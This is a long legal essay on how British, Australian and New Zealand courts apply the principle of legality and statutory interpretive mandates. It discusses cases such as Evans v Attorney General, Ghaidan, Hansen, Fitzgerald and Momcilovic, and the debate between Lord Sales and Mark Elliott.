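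Some Australian judges have extended the principle to statutory rights. In *The Principle of Legality*, Bruce Chen traces this extension to *Buck v Comcare* (1996), which concerned injured workers' right to compensation. Justice Finn said that when a statute leaves doubt, courts should favour the reading that safeguards a right "of sufficient significance to the individual". People now depend on statutes for many of the basics of life, so he thought it outdated to protect only common law rights.

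A larger bench of the same court followed him in *Sinnaiah* (2013). A worker could lose compensation by refusing a rehabilitation programme, but the judges held that someone with several injuries who had missed the programme for only one kept compensation for the others. In *Anglican Care* (2015), two of the three judges used the same approach to preserve workers' right to build up leave while receiving compensation, although a later national law had restricted it.

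Chen finds arguments on both sides but concludes that the principle should not cover statutory rights. Legislatures have created hundreds or perhaps thousands of them, and a drafter could not know which ones a judge would later call significant. It is also hard to say that Parliament was unlikely to limit a right when it created the right and the limit together. In 2018 a New South Wales court gave a commercial fisherman little help for a similar reason, observing that a statutory right is always liable to be changed by statute.

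The point about limits in the same Act fits *Spitalfields*, where councillors' votes and the power to regulate them belong to one scheme, but not *R (O)*, where Parliament created the right in 1981 and the fee power in 2014. A court could reasonably ask whether Parliament had noticed that the later Act was preventing some children from using the earlier right. O might still have lost, because the 2014 Act was fairly explicit about fees.

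Chen also discusses an alternative from Brendan Lim, who would protect "vulnerable" rights whether they come from the common law or from statute. These are rights that politics is poorly suited to protect because they belong to a weak minority or concern democratic representation. Children, who cannot vote, and prisoners would have a good claim under this test. Lim's approach follows naturally from Lord Hoffmann's argument about political cost, although another Australian scholar, Matthew Groves, warns that judges might find "vulnerable" as hard to define as "fundamental".

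### Heightened scrutiny protects a wider range of interests

Despite the ruling on the principle of legality, Tower Hamlets still had to act rationally and for a proper purpose when it restricted votes. Lord Sales said that because voting matters to local democracy, a court should apply heightened scrutiny to a standing order that limits it, demanding a stronger justification than usual. The Trust had conceded that the rule would pass this test. Councillors who had heard officials and residents speak in April were better placed to decide than those who had not, and the public would have less faith in a hearing if councillors who had missed it could decide the outcome.

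In an earlier case under the same power, *Armstrong-Braun* (2001), a rule failed this scrutiny. A Welsh council had adopted a standing order that stopped councillors from putting a motion on the agenda unless another member supported it. The Court of Appeal accepted that the Act allowed such rules, but quashed this one because the council had treated it as a matter of administrative convenience and had not considered the possible damage to democracy.

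Under the principle of legality a court decides how far a power extends, whereas under heightened scrutiny it accepts that the power exists and examines how the official used it. The consequences also differ. The council in *Armstrong-Braun* could have adopted the same rule again after proper thought, but if the court had held that the Act gave no power to make such a rule, only Parliament could have changed the position.

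### Lord Sales's four conditions

Elliott criticised *Spitalfields* for treating the principle of legality as all or nothing. On the court's approach a right either triggers a very strong presumption or triggers none, although judges applying heightened scrutiny adjust it to the importance of the right. Lord Sales replied in November 2025 in a talk to other judges, *Anxious Scrutiny and the Principle of Legality* (Sales, 2025). He set out four conditions for applying the principle:

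1. A constitutional right or principle must be present and closely connected with the case.
2. It must be so clear that Parliament itself can be taken to recognise it. It must then be plausible that Parliament passed the Act on the unspoken assumption that the right would limit it.
3. Judges must identify the right by reasonably objective criteria.
4. The change to the ordinary meaning of the statute must be plausible. The court must explain it in a way that respects Parliament's choice of words and the limits of a judge's own authority.

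Parliament can still override a right that meets all four conditions if it legislates in clear enough words. Elliott disputed three assumptions behind the list in a reply in December.

Lord Sales thinks that few rights should qualify for protection under the principle, because a court using it changes the statute. He says that judges give the words "in substance an amended meaning", and had described this in *Spitalfields* as "radical interpretive surgery". He thinks they need a powerful reason to do it. Elliott answers that a statute has no complete legal meaning until somebody interprets it against the rest of the law, including its basic principles. On this view, the judges are working out what the Act means rather than changing it.

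Neither description settles how many rights should count. Elliott is right that lawyers never read statutes in isolation, and Lord Sales himself says that Parliament legislates against a background of common law rules. But people who read only the words of a statute can get the law wrong, as in *Simms*, and this is a problem whether or not anyone calls the court's reading an amendment. The problem is smaller when judges read a limit into a power to manage prisons than when they read one into a detailed provision, because the limit surprises readers much less. This suggests that judges need a stronger reason in the second case.

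Elliott and Lord Sales also disagree about whether the presumption has a fixed strength. Lord Sales argues that its strength must be fixed, because otherwise nobody could plausibly say that Parliament had the presumption in mind. Elliott would have courts vary its strength with the importance of the right. He cites *Evans v Attorney General* (2015), in which the Supreme Court left very little of a minister's power to override a judicial decision.

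Elliott's account describes what courts do more accurately. In *Privacy International*, Lord Lloyd-Jones said that Parliament could never exclude the High Court's power of review by implication, whereas *Morgan Grenfell* allows a necessary implication to remove legal privilege. Australian judges have likewise demanded clearer words to change criminal trials than to change builders' payments. Lord Sales's best argument is about what courts ought to do. A drafter can work with one known standard, but may struggle to predict how strongly a future court will feel about a particular right.

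The deepest disagreement concerns the second condition. Elliott objects that it counts Parliament's intention twice, since a court would first ask whether legislators accept the right and then whether they meant to override it. A government that wanted to escape the courts could weaken the principle just by making its hostility obvious. Elliott also doubts that judicial review would qualify, because Parliament has so often passed ouster clauses. Elliott thinks that rights deserve protection because they are important in themselves, and that Parliament's power to override them with clear words is enough to respect its sovereignty.

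It is also unclear what evidence would show that legislators accept a right. Statutes would be the obvious evidence, but under *Moohan* a right that comes from statute does not count as a common law right. Almost every member of Parliament would agree that voting is fundamental, so it should pass Lord Sales's second condition more easily than legal privilege does. Yet the courts have refused to protect it. His approach therefore needs another test, based on a right's history at common law, which legislators' views cannot establish.

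Lord Sales's further reason for keeping the principle of legality narrow was that judges who apply it restrain Parliament, whereas heightened scrutiny restrains ministers and councils, which is ordinary work for judges. Elliott replies that the two are not so separate, because courts also read the ordinary limits on official power, such as the duty to act rationally, into Acts. Most of the cases also weaken Lord Sales's contrast in practice. In *Leech* and *UNISON*, for example, judges used the principle to stop ministers from claiming powers that Parliament had never clearly given them.

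### Tasib and the flight from Pakistan

The High Court's recent decisions follow the narrower approach. Sohail Tasib, a Pakistani citizen, came to Britain as a small child in 1998 and in 2006 received indefinite leave to remain, which is permission to live in the country without a time limit. His parents, siblings and wife were all British citizens, but he said he had "never got around to applying" for citizenship. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 52 months in prison for drug and driving offences. He had been carrying heroin and cocaine, and had driven towards a police officer, who had to jump out of the way, before trying to escape.

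Because of a prison service error, the Home Office did not learn of his convictions until 2024. That September he flew to Pakistan with his wife, whose father was seriously ill. While he was there, officials posted the first notice of his deportation to his home in Peterborough and told the airline Emirates not to carry him back. They used a scheme that ministers had made under the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015. The Act lets a scheme specify "classes of passengers" whom officials may stop from travelling, but does not mention people settled in Britain.

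Tasib argued that these general words could not override his right to return. In *Sohail Tasib, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (Farbey, 2026), the judge accepted that a British citizen's right to live in the country is fundamental. Commonwealth citizens such as Tasib had once shared that right at common law, but Parliament had taken it from nearly all of them in Acts passed since 1962. Indefinite leave was only a permission from the Home Secretary. Nobody had cited a case that treated it as a fundamental right, and she was not inclined to recognise a new fundamental right without one.

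The reasoning about Commonwealth citizens is sound, because Parliament removed their right in clear terms. Her point about the lack of earlier cases is weaker, since some court had to be the first to recognise each right on the list. She also thought that the 2015 Act did not affect immigration rights, because under it a refusal to let someone travel does not decide whether they may enter the country. That is formally true, but someone who cannot board a plane cannot use their permission to enter, and in *UNISON* the Supreme Court considered a measure's practical effect.

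Tasib also relied on access to justice, because he would now have to pursue any human rights appeal from abroad. Farbey rejected this argument more convincingly. Parliament had expressly provided for appeals from overseas, and no authority showed that the common law required an appeal from within Britain.

Tasib may still succeed without relying on a fundamental right. After the hearing, another High Court judge ruled that officials could not use this part of the scheme against someone with no suspected link to terrorism. The Home Secretary sought permission to appeal, and Farbey left the point undecided with both sides' agreement.

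### Ismailov and sanctions on a nephew

Sarvar Ismailov had lived in Britain since he was 13. Britain imposed sanctions on his uncle, the Uzbek-Russian billionaire Alisher Usmanov, in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 lets ministers impose sanctions on people "associated with" someone involved in the conduct they want to stop, and define that phrase in regulations. In July 2022 they extended the definition to immediate family, including nieces and nephews. Eight days after the change took effect, they froze Ismailov's assets. *Sarvar Ismailov (No 2) V Secretary of State* (Saini, 2026) records that nobody suggested he had done anything to destabilise Ukraine.

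Ismailov's lawyers argued that the principle of legality did not allow ministers to expose someone to sanctions because of a "pure accident of birth". Mr Justice Saini, who before the hearing had drawn both sides' attention to Lord Sales's talk, called the principle a narrow rule of construction "and no more", and held that it could not help Ismailov because the Act was clear. In his view, Parliament had "squarely confronted" the possibility of sanctions based on association alone, and had left ministers to define association. UK Human Rights Blog's *What does the principle of “legality” mean in public law?* (2026) welcomed the judgment for separating several arguments that lawyers often conflate under the word "legality".

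Elliott's *Ismailov v Foreign Secretary*, on Public Law for Everyone, is much more critical. One of Elliott's complaints is that the judge thought only rights under the European Convention could be at stake, when the common law has protected property for centuries. Elliott is plainly right about property, since the Supreme Court applied the principle to frozen assets in *Ahmed*. But the mistake may not have mattered much, because Ismailov's lawyers had concentrated on arbitrariness and legal certainty, and Parliament had expressly authorised asset freezes in the 2018 Act, though it was unclear whose assets ministers could freeze.

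Elliott argues that Parliament approved sanctions for association without saying how far association extends. The argument is strong because, under the test in *Coco*, a legislature must have both considered an interference with a right and decided on it. Parliament had considered people associated with wrongdoers, but nothing in the phrase shows that it had decided to include relatives who might have no dealings with them.

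In *Haneef* (2007), the Federal Court of Australia read similar words more narrowly. An Indian doctor working in Queensland had lost his visa because of his "association" with second cousins whom British police suspected of terrorism. The court held that an innocent family relationship was not enough. The British Act is harder to read narrowly because it expressly lets ministers define the term, but that power need not be unlimited.

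Elliott goes too far in suggesting that, on Lord Sales's theory, the principle would almost never apply. Elliott argues that if a statute's natural meaning conflicts with a right, a court could never believe that legislators wanted the right to prevail. But Lord Sales asks whether Parliament generally accepts the right. Parliament can generally accept a right such as access to the courts and still pass a loosely worded Act that threatens it.

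A broader view of the principle might not have saved Ismailov. Ministers pointed to his business links with his uncle, Usmanov, including their past involvement with Everton Football Club, and feared that Usmanov might use him to avoid sanctions. They did not freeze every relative's assets automatically. UK Human Rights Blog notes that Saini examined for himself whether the sanctions were proportionate and found that they were, though he gave weight to the government's judgment on foreign affairs. If the court had read the Act as allowing sanctions on relatives only where ministers could justify them, the kind of limit Elliott favours, it would have asked much the same question. Ismailov needed a flat rule that kinship alone is not association. Even then, ministers could have tried to show that he had benefited financially from his uncle, which the regulations treat as a separate ground.

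## Evans v Attorney General and the charge that judges rewrite statutes

Lord Sales wants to keep the principle of legality narrow because he thinks judges who apply it change what a statute says. Critics who share this worry often cite *Regina (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015), where the UK Supreme Court quashed a ministerial veto that an Act seemed to allow in plain terms.

### The Prince's letters

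The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask a public authority for information. Some information is exempt outright. Other information has only a qualified exemption, so the authority must disclose it unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Someone whose request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

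In April 2005 Rob Evans, a *Guardian* journalist, asked seven government departments for the letters that ministers and Prince Charles, then heir to the throne, had exchanged over the previous seven months. The departments refused, and in 2009 the Commissioner agreed with them. Evans appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which has the same status as the High Court. It heard six days of evidence and argument and decided in September 2012 that he was entitled to the "advocacy correspondence", 27 items in which the Prince promoted causes he cared about.

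The departments did not appeal. Instead, four weeks later, the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, used section 53 of the Act. Under that section, a notice requiring disclosure "shall cease to have effect" if a Cabinet minister or the Attorney General gives the Commissioner a certificate within twenty working days. The certificate must state that the minister or Attorney General has "on reasonable grounds formed the opinion" that there was "no failure" to comply with the Act. If anyone has appealed, the twenty days run from the end of the appeal.

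Grieve accepted in his certificate that there were good general arguments for openness. But he thought the letters helped prepare the Prince to be king, and that publishing them might make him look politically partisan. Evans challenged the certificate and won in the Supreme Court by five votes to two. The government released the letters in May 2015.

### Three readings of "reasonable grounds"

The judges all accepted that section 53 allowed a minister to override a tribunal in some circumstances. They disagreed about whether he had "reasonable grounds" if he had considered the same material as the tribunal but weighed the public interest differently.

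Lord Neuberger, with Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, thought that Grieve could not override the court merely because he disagreed with it. He started from the principles that nobody, least of all the executive, may set aside a court's decision, and that courts review what ministers do. Grieve's reading, he said, "flouts the first principle and stands the second principle on its head". Relying on *Simms*, he held that only "crystal clear" words could give a minister such a power, and that the section's one reference to appeals merely set a time limit. He conceded that "reasonable grounds" could, in ordinary English, cover Grieve's certificate, but held that in this context it was not reasonable to override a court after a full public hearing just because a minister, "admittedly reasonably", took a different view. A minister could therefore reasonably disagree with a court and still lack reasonable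 grounds for overriding it, and Lord Wilson remarked that Lord Neuberger's wording "squarely confronts the paradox".

On Lord Neuberger's reading, a minister could still issue a certificate if circumstances had changed since the tribunal's decision or the decision was demonstrably flawed. Neither is likely to come to light within twenty working days, and a department can often appeal against a flawed decision. His best example was a case that had gone through two tribunals. The second normally hears only points of law, so a department might be able to use new evidence only in a certificate. He accepted that this left the section "a very narrow range of potential application".

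He also thought, provisionally, that ministers had more freedom to override the Commissioner than to override a tribunal. Oddly, on that view, Grieve could have vetoed disclosure more easily if the Commissioner had sided with Evans at the start than he could after the Commissioner had sided with the departments.

Lord Mance and Lady Hale thought Parliament must have intended a wider power. A minister could accept the tribunal's findings and weigh the competing interests differently, if he gave "properly explained and solid reasons". But he would need "the clearest possible justification" to contradict the findings, because the tribunal had heard witnesses under cross-examination, while the minister had consulted in private. Grieve failed this test. The tribunal had found that the Prince's lobbying of ministers was not preparation for kingship, and that he would have to stop it when he became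 king. Grieve treated the letters as preparation without explaining why the tribunal was wrong. He also doubted that the correspondence could continue without secrecy, although the tribunal had found that years of publicity had not deterred the Prince.

Lord Hughes dissented, writing that the rule of law is "not the same as a rule that courts must ...". He agreed that only the clearest language would let a minister override a court, but he found that language in section 53. He thought Parliament would have said so if it had wanted to limit the power to cases of fresh evidence or flawed decisions.

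Lord Wilson, also dissenting, said that the Court of Appeal, whose reading Lord Neuberger had largely adopted, had not interpreted the section: "It re-wrote it." He relied partly on the history of the bill. In an early version, the Commissioner could only recommend that an authority disclose information with a qualified exemption. The House of Commons made disclosure enforceable and added the veto at the same stage. Lord Wilson also pointed out that the departments could have appealed only on a point of law, but their disagreement was about the public interest. A certificate was therefore their only option, which in his view made this a typical case for using one.

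| Judges | Can a minister override a tribunal by weighing the public interest differently? | Did section 53 authorise this certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuberger, Kerr, Reed | No | No |
| Mance, Hale | Yes, if he gives solid reasons and respects the tribunal's findings | No |
| Hughes, Wilson | Yes, on rational grounds | Yes |

Four of the seven judges therefore rejected Lord Neuberger's reading, although Evans won. Six of them also held that EU law required the release of any environmental information in the letters, whatever section 53 meant.

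### Did the presumption defeat plain text?

Ekins and Forsyth (2015), in *Judging the Public Interest*, call Lord Neuberger's interpretation "strained and implausible" and say it would in effect have removed section 53 from the statute book. The two law professors were writing for the Judicial Power Project at Policy Exchange, a think tank that wants Parliament to rein in the courts. They argue that Parliament gave the final decision to a minister who answers to Parliament, and that the judges took it away. They take no view on whether the public should have seen the letters. The barrister Martin Chamberlain thought they had made "a compelling case" that the majority had distorted the section's meaning.

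Defenders of Lord Neuberger can reply, as Mark Elliott argues against Lord Sales, that the words of a statute have no complete legal meaning apart from the rest of the law. The legal theorist Trevor Allan traces the split in *Evans* to "different understandings of the concept of law itself". The reply is plausible for a word like "reasonable", which always takes some of its meaning from its setting. Reasonable grounds for a constable to stop a car would not be reasonable grounds for a judge to convict the driver.

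Even under the strict Australian test in *Coco*, a necessary implication displaces the presumption when a provision would otherwise be "inoperative or meaningless". Parliament expressly allowed ministers to issue certificates after an appeal. Evans's own lawyer said it would "almost never" be reasonable for a minister to disagree with a court that had ordered disclosure, which would leave that power close to inoperative. A judge could therefore apply the principle faithfully and still rule for the Attorney General, as Lord Hughes did.

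The charge of rewriting is fair against Lord Neuberger's use of the principle in *Evans*, but not against most of the other cases. After *Leech* the Home Secretary could still make rules for managing prisons, and after *UNISON* the Lord Chancellor could still charge fees. Elliott, writing on Public Law for Everyone, accepts that *Evans* was not a typical application and that it left the veto "largely nugatory".

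A milder version of the charge does apply to the principle of legality itself, because since *Simms* judges have been willing to use the principle even when a statute's text is unambiguous. Judges have also departed from ordinary meaning under the Human Rights Act, in cases such as *Ghaidan* (2004), but Parliament had told them to do so in that Act.

### Who chose the principles?

Critics also object that judges decide which rights and principles Parliament must address clearly. In *The Principle of Legality*, Jason Varuhas quotes the lawyer Tom Hickman's remark that many fundamental rights cases could be accused of drawing their authority from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, a work of political philosophy, rather than from the law reports. Varuhas also notes that judges sometimes give very little reasoning when they refuse to recognise a right.

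This objection is weak against *Evans*, because Lord Neuberger was applying an old principle, that ministers must obey the courts, and the judges disagreed about how far it extended. Lord Wilson himself cited a 1607 judgment in which Coke denied that King James I could decide questions of law. But Lord Wilson thought weighing public interests was different, and quoted Lord Hoffmann's view that in a democracy such decisions belong to elected bodies or people accountable to them.

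The objection is stronger against the principle of legality in general, because the courts have no agreed way of deciding which newer or more abstract values it protects. Lord Sales's four conditions are an attempt to provide one. The usual defence is that Parliament can override any right the principle protects, so a mistaken choice by the judges is not final.

### What could the drafter have written?

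That defence assumes that legislators can tell which words will be enough. Lord Neuberger thought Parliament had been warned, because in two cases before 2000 courts had stopped officials from contradicting an independent decision-maker on a point already settled:

- In *Powergen* (1997), a planning inspector held an inquiry and found that the road access to a proposed development was safe. The highway authority could not then block the work by insisting that it was unsafe.
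- In *Danaei* (1997), an immigration adjudicator believed an Iranian's account of why he had left Iran, though he rejected the man's asylum appeal. The Home Secretary could not then disbelieve that account when he considered a further application.

Lord Hughes and Lord Wilson answered that no statute in those cases had given the official an express power to disagree. That is the better view. A drafter who had read both decisions and wanted to avoid the same result would probably have written an express power of override, as Parliament did in section 53.

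The drafters knew the general rule. The House of Lords decided *Simms* in July 1999, and the veto entered the bill in the spring of 2000. But a drafter who knows that courts require clear words may still not know which words they will find clear. Even the judges in *Evans*, who all knew *Simms*, disagreed about section 53.

Parliament could now solve the problem by adding one sentence to the Act, such as "A minister may give a certificate even if a court or tribunal has considered the same evidence and decided that the public interest favours disclosure." Any member of Parliament would understand that sentence, but nobody in 2000 could have been sure that the Act needed it.

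This problem of notice affects the principle of legality itself and gets worse as the presumption gets stronger. Varuhas finds that judges apply a hierarchy in which the most important rights are the hardest to displace, and that in some contexts even a necessary implication is not enough. This variation makes the fixed standard Lord Sales favours more attractive.

Defending the principle with Lord Hoffmann's argument that Parliament must confront what it is doing raises a further difficulty, because evidence that members did confront the issue should then count for something. Varuhas treats *Ahmed* as a notable exception because the judges consulted Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In *Evans* there was evidence that members had considered the veto. While the bill was in the Commons, a minister promised that the government would use the power only in exceptional cases and after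 a collective Cabinet decision. Lord Hughes called the veto "the Parliamentary price" of making disclosure orders enforceable, but Lord Neuberger thought the history of the bill was "at best equivocal".

He had a point, because members could have accepted a veto without asking whether a minister could use it against a court that had heard all the evidence. People who read the Act are also entitled to rely on its words, as the High Court of Australia held in *Saeed*. But that argument concerns fair notice to the public, and it does not support the claim that nobody in Parliament noticed what the section might do.

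### When interpretation becomes review of policy

Ekins and Forsyth criticise Lord Mance's judgment on a separate ground. They accept that he gave the section a wider meaning than Lord Neuberger did, but argue that he then examined Grieve's reasons so closely that the minister lost the power in practice. Lord Neuberger also doubted this approach, because he could not see why a minister had to accept the tribunal's view of a constitutional convention but not its view of the public interest, when both were matters of judgment.

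Lord Wilson thought Grieve had not disagreed with the tribunal about any ordinary fact. That is a reasonable reading of the certificate on the value of the letters as preparation for kingship, because Grieve had said they had this value whether or not they fell within the convention that the heir learns the business of government. It is less convincing on whether disclosure would stop the Prince from writing, because the tribunal had evidence about that and Grieve offered none.

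Whoever is right, the dispute has little to do with the principle of legality. Parliament required "reasonable grounds", so a court had to decide how much reasoning that phrase called for. Even if Lord Mance was too strict with Grieve, that would not show anything wrong with a presumption about general words.

The complaint about policy has more force where judges use the principle to read a test of justification into a statute that does not contain one, as they did in *Leech*, *Daly* and *UNISON*. Varuhas calls this the "augmented" principle, and notes that the courts did not apply it between *Daly* and *UNISON*. A judge who asks whether a fee was higher than necessary comes close to asking whether it was good policy. In 2019 the Supreme Court drew on *UNISON* when it held that the prime minister had acted unlawfully by having Parliament suspended for five weeks without reasonable justification.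 The power to suspend Parliament did not come from a statute, so there were no general words to interpret.

Lord Neuberger's judgment is less vulnerable than *UNISON* on this point. He decided that a minister could not override a court merely because the minister disagreed with it, and he did not assess whether secrecy or openness was better for the country.

### How Parliament and the government responded

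Parliament changed the law on royal letters before *Evans* reached the Supreme Court. Since January 2011, the exemption for communications with the monarch, the heir and the second in line to the throne has been absolute, so the same request would now fail without a veto. The change did not apply to Evans's request, which he made in 2005.

Ekins and Forsyth drafted a short bill to restore the veto for other information. They suggested that Elliott expected the courts might refuse to apply such an Act, but he questioned that description of his position in *Ekins and Forsyth on Evans* (Public Law for Everyone, 2015). If courts did refuse, Parliament could no longer override a judgment by legislating in clearer words. But judges gave effect to the clear words of section 11A in *LA (Albania)*, which suggests that they would apply such an Act too.

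The government took up the wider argument in 2020, when it appointed a panel under the barrister Lord Faulks to review administrative law. Policy Exchange's *How to Improve the Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2021) records that Varuhas made submissions to the panel. According to Ekins's *How to Reform Judicial Review* (2021), the panel's March 2021 report described how courts had expanded the principle of legality well beyond its original formulation. But the panel was wary of legislating on such questions, because an Act would be difficult to draft, controversial and likely to meet resistance from judges. It also said that the government could always ask Parliament to reverse a particular judgment.

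Ekins thought the panel too cautious, and urged the government to reverse *Evans*, *UNISON* and the ruling on the suspension of Parliament. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 reversed *Cart* but not the other three. Ekins concedes that an Act can undo the effect of a judgment more easily than it can show that the judges' reasoning was unsound. This limits Parliament's ability to respond to the courts, since judges can use the same reasoning in later cases. But Parliament has had more than a decade to restore the veto, and the words that divided the judges in *Evans* are still in section 53.

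## Statutes that tell courts to read laws consistently with rights

Critics of *Evans* say the judges rewrote an Act without permission. Some legislatures have given judges a kind of permission in advance through an interpretive mandate, a statutory duty to read other laws consistently with listed rights where possible. Britain, New Zealand and the Australian state of Victoria each have one. Geiringer points out in *It's Interpretation, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that courts in Britain and New Zealand cannot strike down an Act that breaches rights, so both systems rely heavily on interpretation.

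### A surviving partner and the Rent Act

Hugh Wallwyn-James rented a basement flat in London from 1983 and lived there with his partner, Juan Godin-Mendoza. After Wallwyn-James died in January 2001, the landlord, Ahmad Ghaidan, sued to get the flat back.

Under the Rent Act 1977, a tenant's surviving spouse could take over the tenancy at a controlled rent. In 1988 Parliament extended this right to anyone who had lived with the tenant "as his or her wife or husband". Other relatives could get only a less secure tenancy at a market rent. In an earlier case, *Fitzpatrick*, the House of Lords had held that the 1988 words did not cover same-sex couples.

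The Human Rights Act 1998 was in force by the time Wallwyn-James died. Under section 3(1), statutes "must be read and given effect in a way which is compatible" with rights under the European Convention, "so far as it is possible to do so". In *Ghaidan v. Godin-Mendoza* (2004), all five judges in the House of Lords agreed that the Rent Act discriminated against same-sex couples without good reason. Four held that they could remedy this by interpretation, so Godin-Mendoza kept the protected tenancy.

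Lord Nicholls, in the majority, held that section 3 applies even when a statute is unambiguous. It may require a court to depart from the intention of the Parliament that passed the older Act, because Parliament instructed courts to do so in 1998. A court can also add words, since otherwise people's rights would depend on the drafter's choice of phrase, a "semantic lottery". But the new meaning must not contradict a fundamental feature of the Act, and judges must not make policy choices they are not equipped to make. Lord Nicholls thought the reason for letting a surviving partner stay in a shared home applied equally to same-sex couples.

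Lord Rodger illustrated the limits of section 3 with *Anderson* (2002), which concerned the same kind of ministerial power as *Pierson*. The Convention required a judge, not the Home Secretary, to decide how long a murderer should spend in prison as punishment. The statute clearly gave the decision to the Home Secretary, and Lord Bingham said it would be "judicial vandalism" to interpret the statute as excluding the minister.

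Lord Millett, dissenting in *Ghaidan*, thought that the Rent Act was essentially about relationships between men and women. Parliament had widened the protected group from widows to all spouses in 1980, and then to unmarried couples in 1988. He imagined a statute about "Siamese cats" that Parliament amends to cover Persian cats, and then all cats. A court could not, in his view, read the final version to include dogs. Parliament was also considering a bill on civil partnerships that would settle the matter.

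Lord Millett was probably right about what Parliament intended in 1988, but that is not decisive under section 3. His objection still reveals a weakness in the majority's test. Judges must decide whether the provision's fundamental feature is that two people shared a home as a couple, or that a man and a woman did, before they can decide whether a new reading contradicts it.

### Why "proved" moved in Britain but not in New Zealand

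Under section 6 of the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990, if an enactment "can be given a meaning that is consistent with" the rights listed in the Act, "that meaning shall be preferred to any other meaning".

In *Paul Rodney Hansen v The Queen* (2007), a man convicted of possessing cannabis for supply relied on this section before the Supreme Court of New Zealand. New Zealand law presumed that anyone with more than 28 grams of cannabis plant intended to supply it "until the contrary is proved". The trial judge had told the jury that Hansen had to prove he had no such intention. Hansen argued that he should only have to point to some evidence of another purpose, after which the prosecution would have to prove its case as usual.

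The difference could decide a trial. Suppose the jurors think it as likely as not that the cannabis was for the accused's own use. If he has to prove personal use, they must convict him, because he has not shown that it is more likely than not. But they must acquit him if he only has to point to some evidence of it, because the prosecution has not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he intended to supply the cannabis.

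All five judges agreed that the presumption conflicted with the right to be presumed innocent. They still dismissed Hansen's appeal, because they thought "proved" clearly put the burden of persuasion on him. In *Lambert*, another drugs case, British judges had instead read "if he proves" as requiring only sufficient evidence, according to Lord Steyn's list of section 3 decisions in *Ghaidan*.

The wording of the two mandates hardly explains this contrast, because "can be given" and "possible" mean much the same in ordinary English. Section 6 of the New Zealand Act does not contain the word "reasonable", although Lord Steyn said the Act required a reasonable interpretation and that the British Parliament had deliberately rejected that model. The difference therefore owes more to how judges have applied the mandates. The New Zealand judges had the better argument about language, since "proved"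 has a settled legal meaning, while the British judges gave more weight to Parliament's instruction to protect rights. The legal blog NZ Criminal Law (2005) notes that New Zealand's courts had already refused, in *Phillips*, to reinterpret the same drugs provision.

*Hansen* also settled how judges should treat justified limits on rights. Section 5 of the Bill of Rights allows limits that can be justified in a free and democratic society. Three of the five judges held that a statute imposing only such limits is consistent with the Bill of Rights, so a judge needs to look for another meaning only if the ordinary one restricts a right without sufficient justification. Three judges, though not the same three, thought the cannabis presumption was an unjustified limit, but they had no other meaning to adopt.

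### Seven years for a kiss

Daniel Fitzgerald had a serious and long-standing mental illness. In December 2016 he tried to kiss a woman on the mouth in a Wellington street, but she moved her head and he kissed her cheek. The courts convicted him of indecent assault, his third "strike" under a sentencing law for repeat offenders. That law said that, "despite any other enactment", the High Court "must sentence the offender to the maximum term of imprisonment", so he received seven years.

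In *Daniel Clinton Fitzgerald v R* (2021), the prosecution accepted before the Supreme Court of New Zealand that Fitzgerald's sentence breached section 9 of the Bill of Rights, which forbids "disproportionately severe" punishment, but argued that the sentencing law's wording was too clear to interpret differently. Four of the five judges disagreed and read into the law an exception for sentences that would breach section 9. They sent the case back for an ordinary sentence that took Fitzgerald's mental illness into account.

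The majority judges gave different reasons, as NZ Criminal Law's *Rights consistent reading-down of the three strikes sentencing legislation* (2021) explains. Chief Justice Winkelmann thought section 6 went further than the principle of legality, and used it to add the exception. Justices O'Regan and Arnold relied mainly on the principle of legality. They thought section 6 required a similar approach, and noted that Parliament could easily have said the sentence applied despite the Bill of Rights. Justice Glazebrook relied on ordinary interpretation, including the principle of legality, but thought section 6 might go further.

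One objection is that the Bill of Rights is itself an enactment, so "any other enactment" literally includes it. Justice William Young, dissenting, thought the language, scheme and purpose of the law left no room for an exception. In a report for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, Partridge criticises the majority for departing from settled constitutional limits on judges.

*Fitzgerald* and *Hansen* conflict less than they seem to. The reading Hansen proposed would have replaced, in every case, the burden of proof that Parliament had chosen, whereas the exception in *Fitzgerald* left the maximum sentence in force for most third strikes. Lord Millett drew a similar distinction in *Ghaidan* between adding a missing qualification and contradicting the text. Even so, a mandatory sentence is meant to stop judges from making exceptions, and the majority in *Fitzgerald* relied on the assumption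 that Parliament had not meant to require such extreme sentences.

Fitzgerald had served four and a half years by the time he won. *The ongoing implications of Fitzgerald and the three-strikes law* (Mulgan and Taghavi, 2022) reports that the High Court awarded him $450,000. The Court of Appeal then allowed the government's appeal against the award, and in *Daniel Clinton Fitzgerald v Attorney-General* (2024) the Supreme Court of New Zealand agreed to consider whether that decision was right. Parliament repealed the three-strikes law in 2022 and passed a new version in 2024 that lets judges avoid manifestly unjust sentences.

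New Zealand judges do not always interpret strict laws in a way that protects rights. Franks Ogilvie's *Case Brief* describes a 2026 case about confiscated gang patches. The High Court accepted that the principle of legality protected property rights, but held that Parliament had overridden them by necessary implication.

### Momcilovic and the modest Australian mandate

In January 2006 police found more than 700 grams of substances containing methylamphetamine in Vera Momcilovic's Melbourne apartment. Her partner, who mostly lived there, admitted he was keeping the drugs to sell and said she knew nothing about them. Section 5 of Victoria's drugs statute treated the occupier of premises as possessing any drug found there "unless the person satisfies the court to the contrary". The trial judge told the jury that Momcilovic had to prove she did not know about the drugs, and the jury convicted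 her of trafficking.

Section 32(1) of Victoria's Charter of Human Rights and Responsibilities Act 2006 requires courts to interpret statutes "in a way that is compatible with human rights", so far as that is possible "consistently with their purpose". In *Momcilovic v The Queen* (2011), Momcilovic's lawyers asked the High Court of Australia for much the same reading as Hansen's had sought. Chief Justice French refused, because neither the Charter nor the common law could turn her duty to satisfy the court into a duty merely to produce some evidence.

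Momcilovic nevertheless won a new trial. French held that section 5 did not apply to the trafficking offence, so the prosecution had to prove that she knew about the drugs. Section 5 was worded to apply "for the purposes of this Act", and trafficking was an offence under the same Act, so French had read general words down, much as a court does under the principle of legality. He thought section 32 worked in the same way as that principle but protected a wider range of rights. Chen (2018) notes in *The French Court and the Principle of Legality* that lawyers have equated section 32 with the principle.

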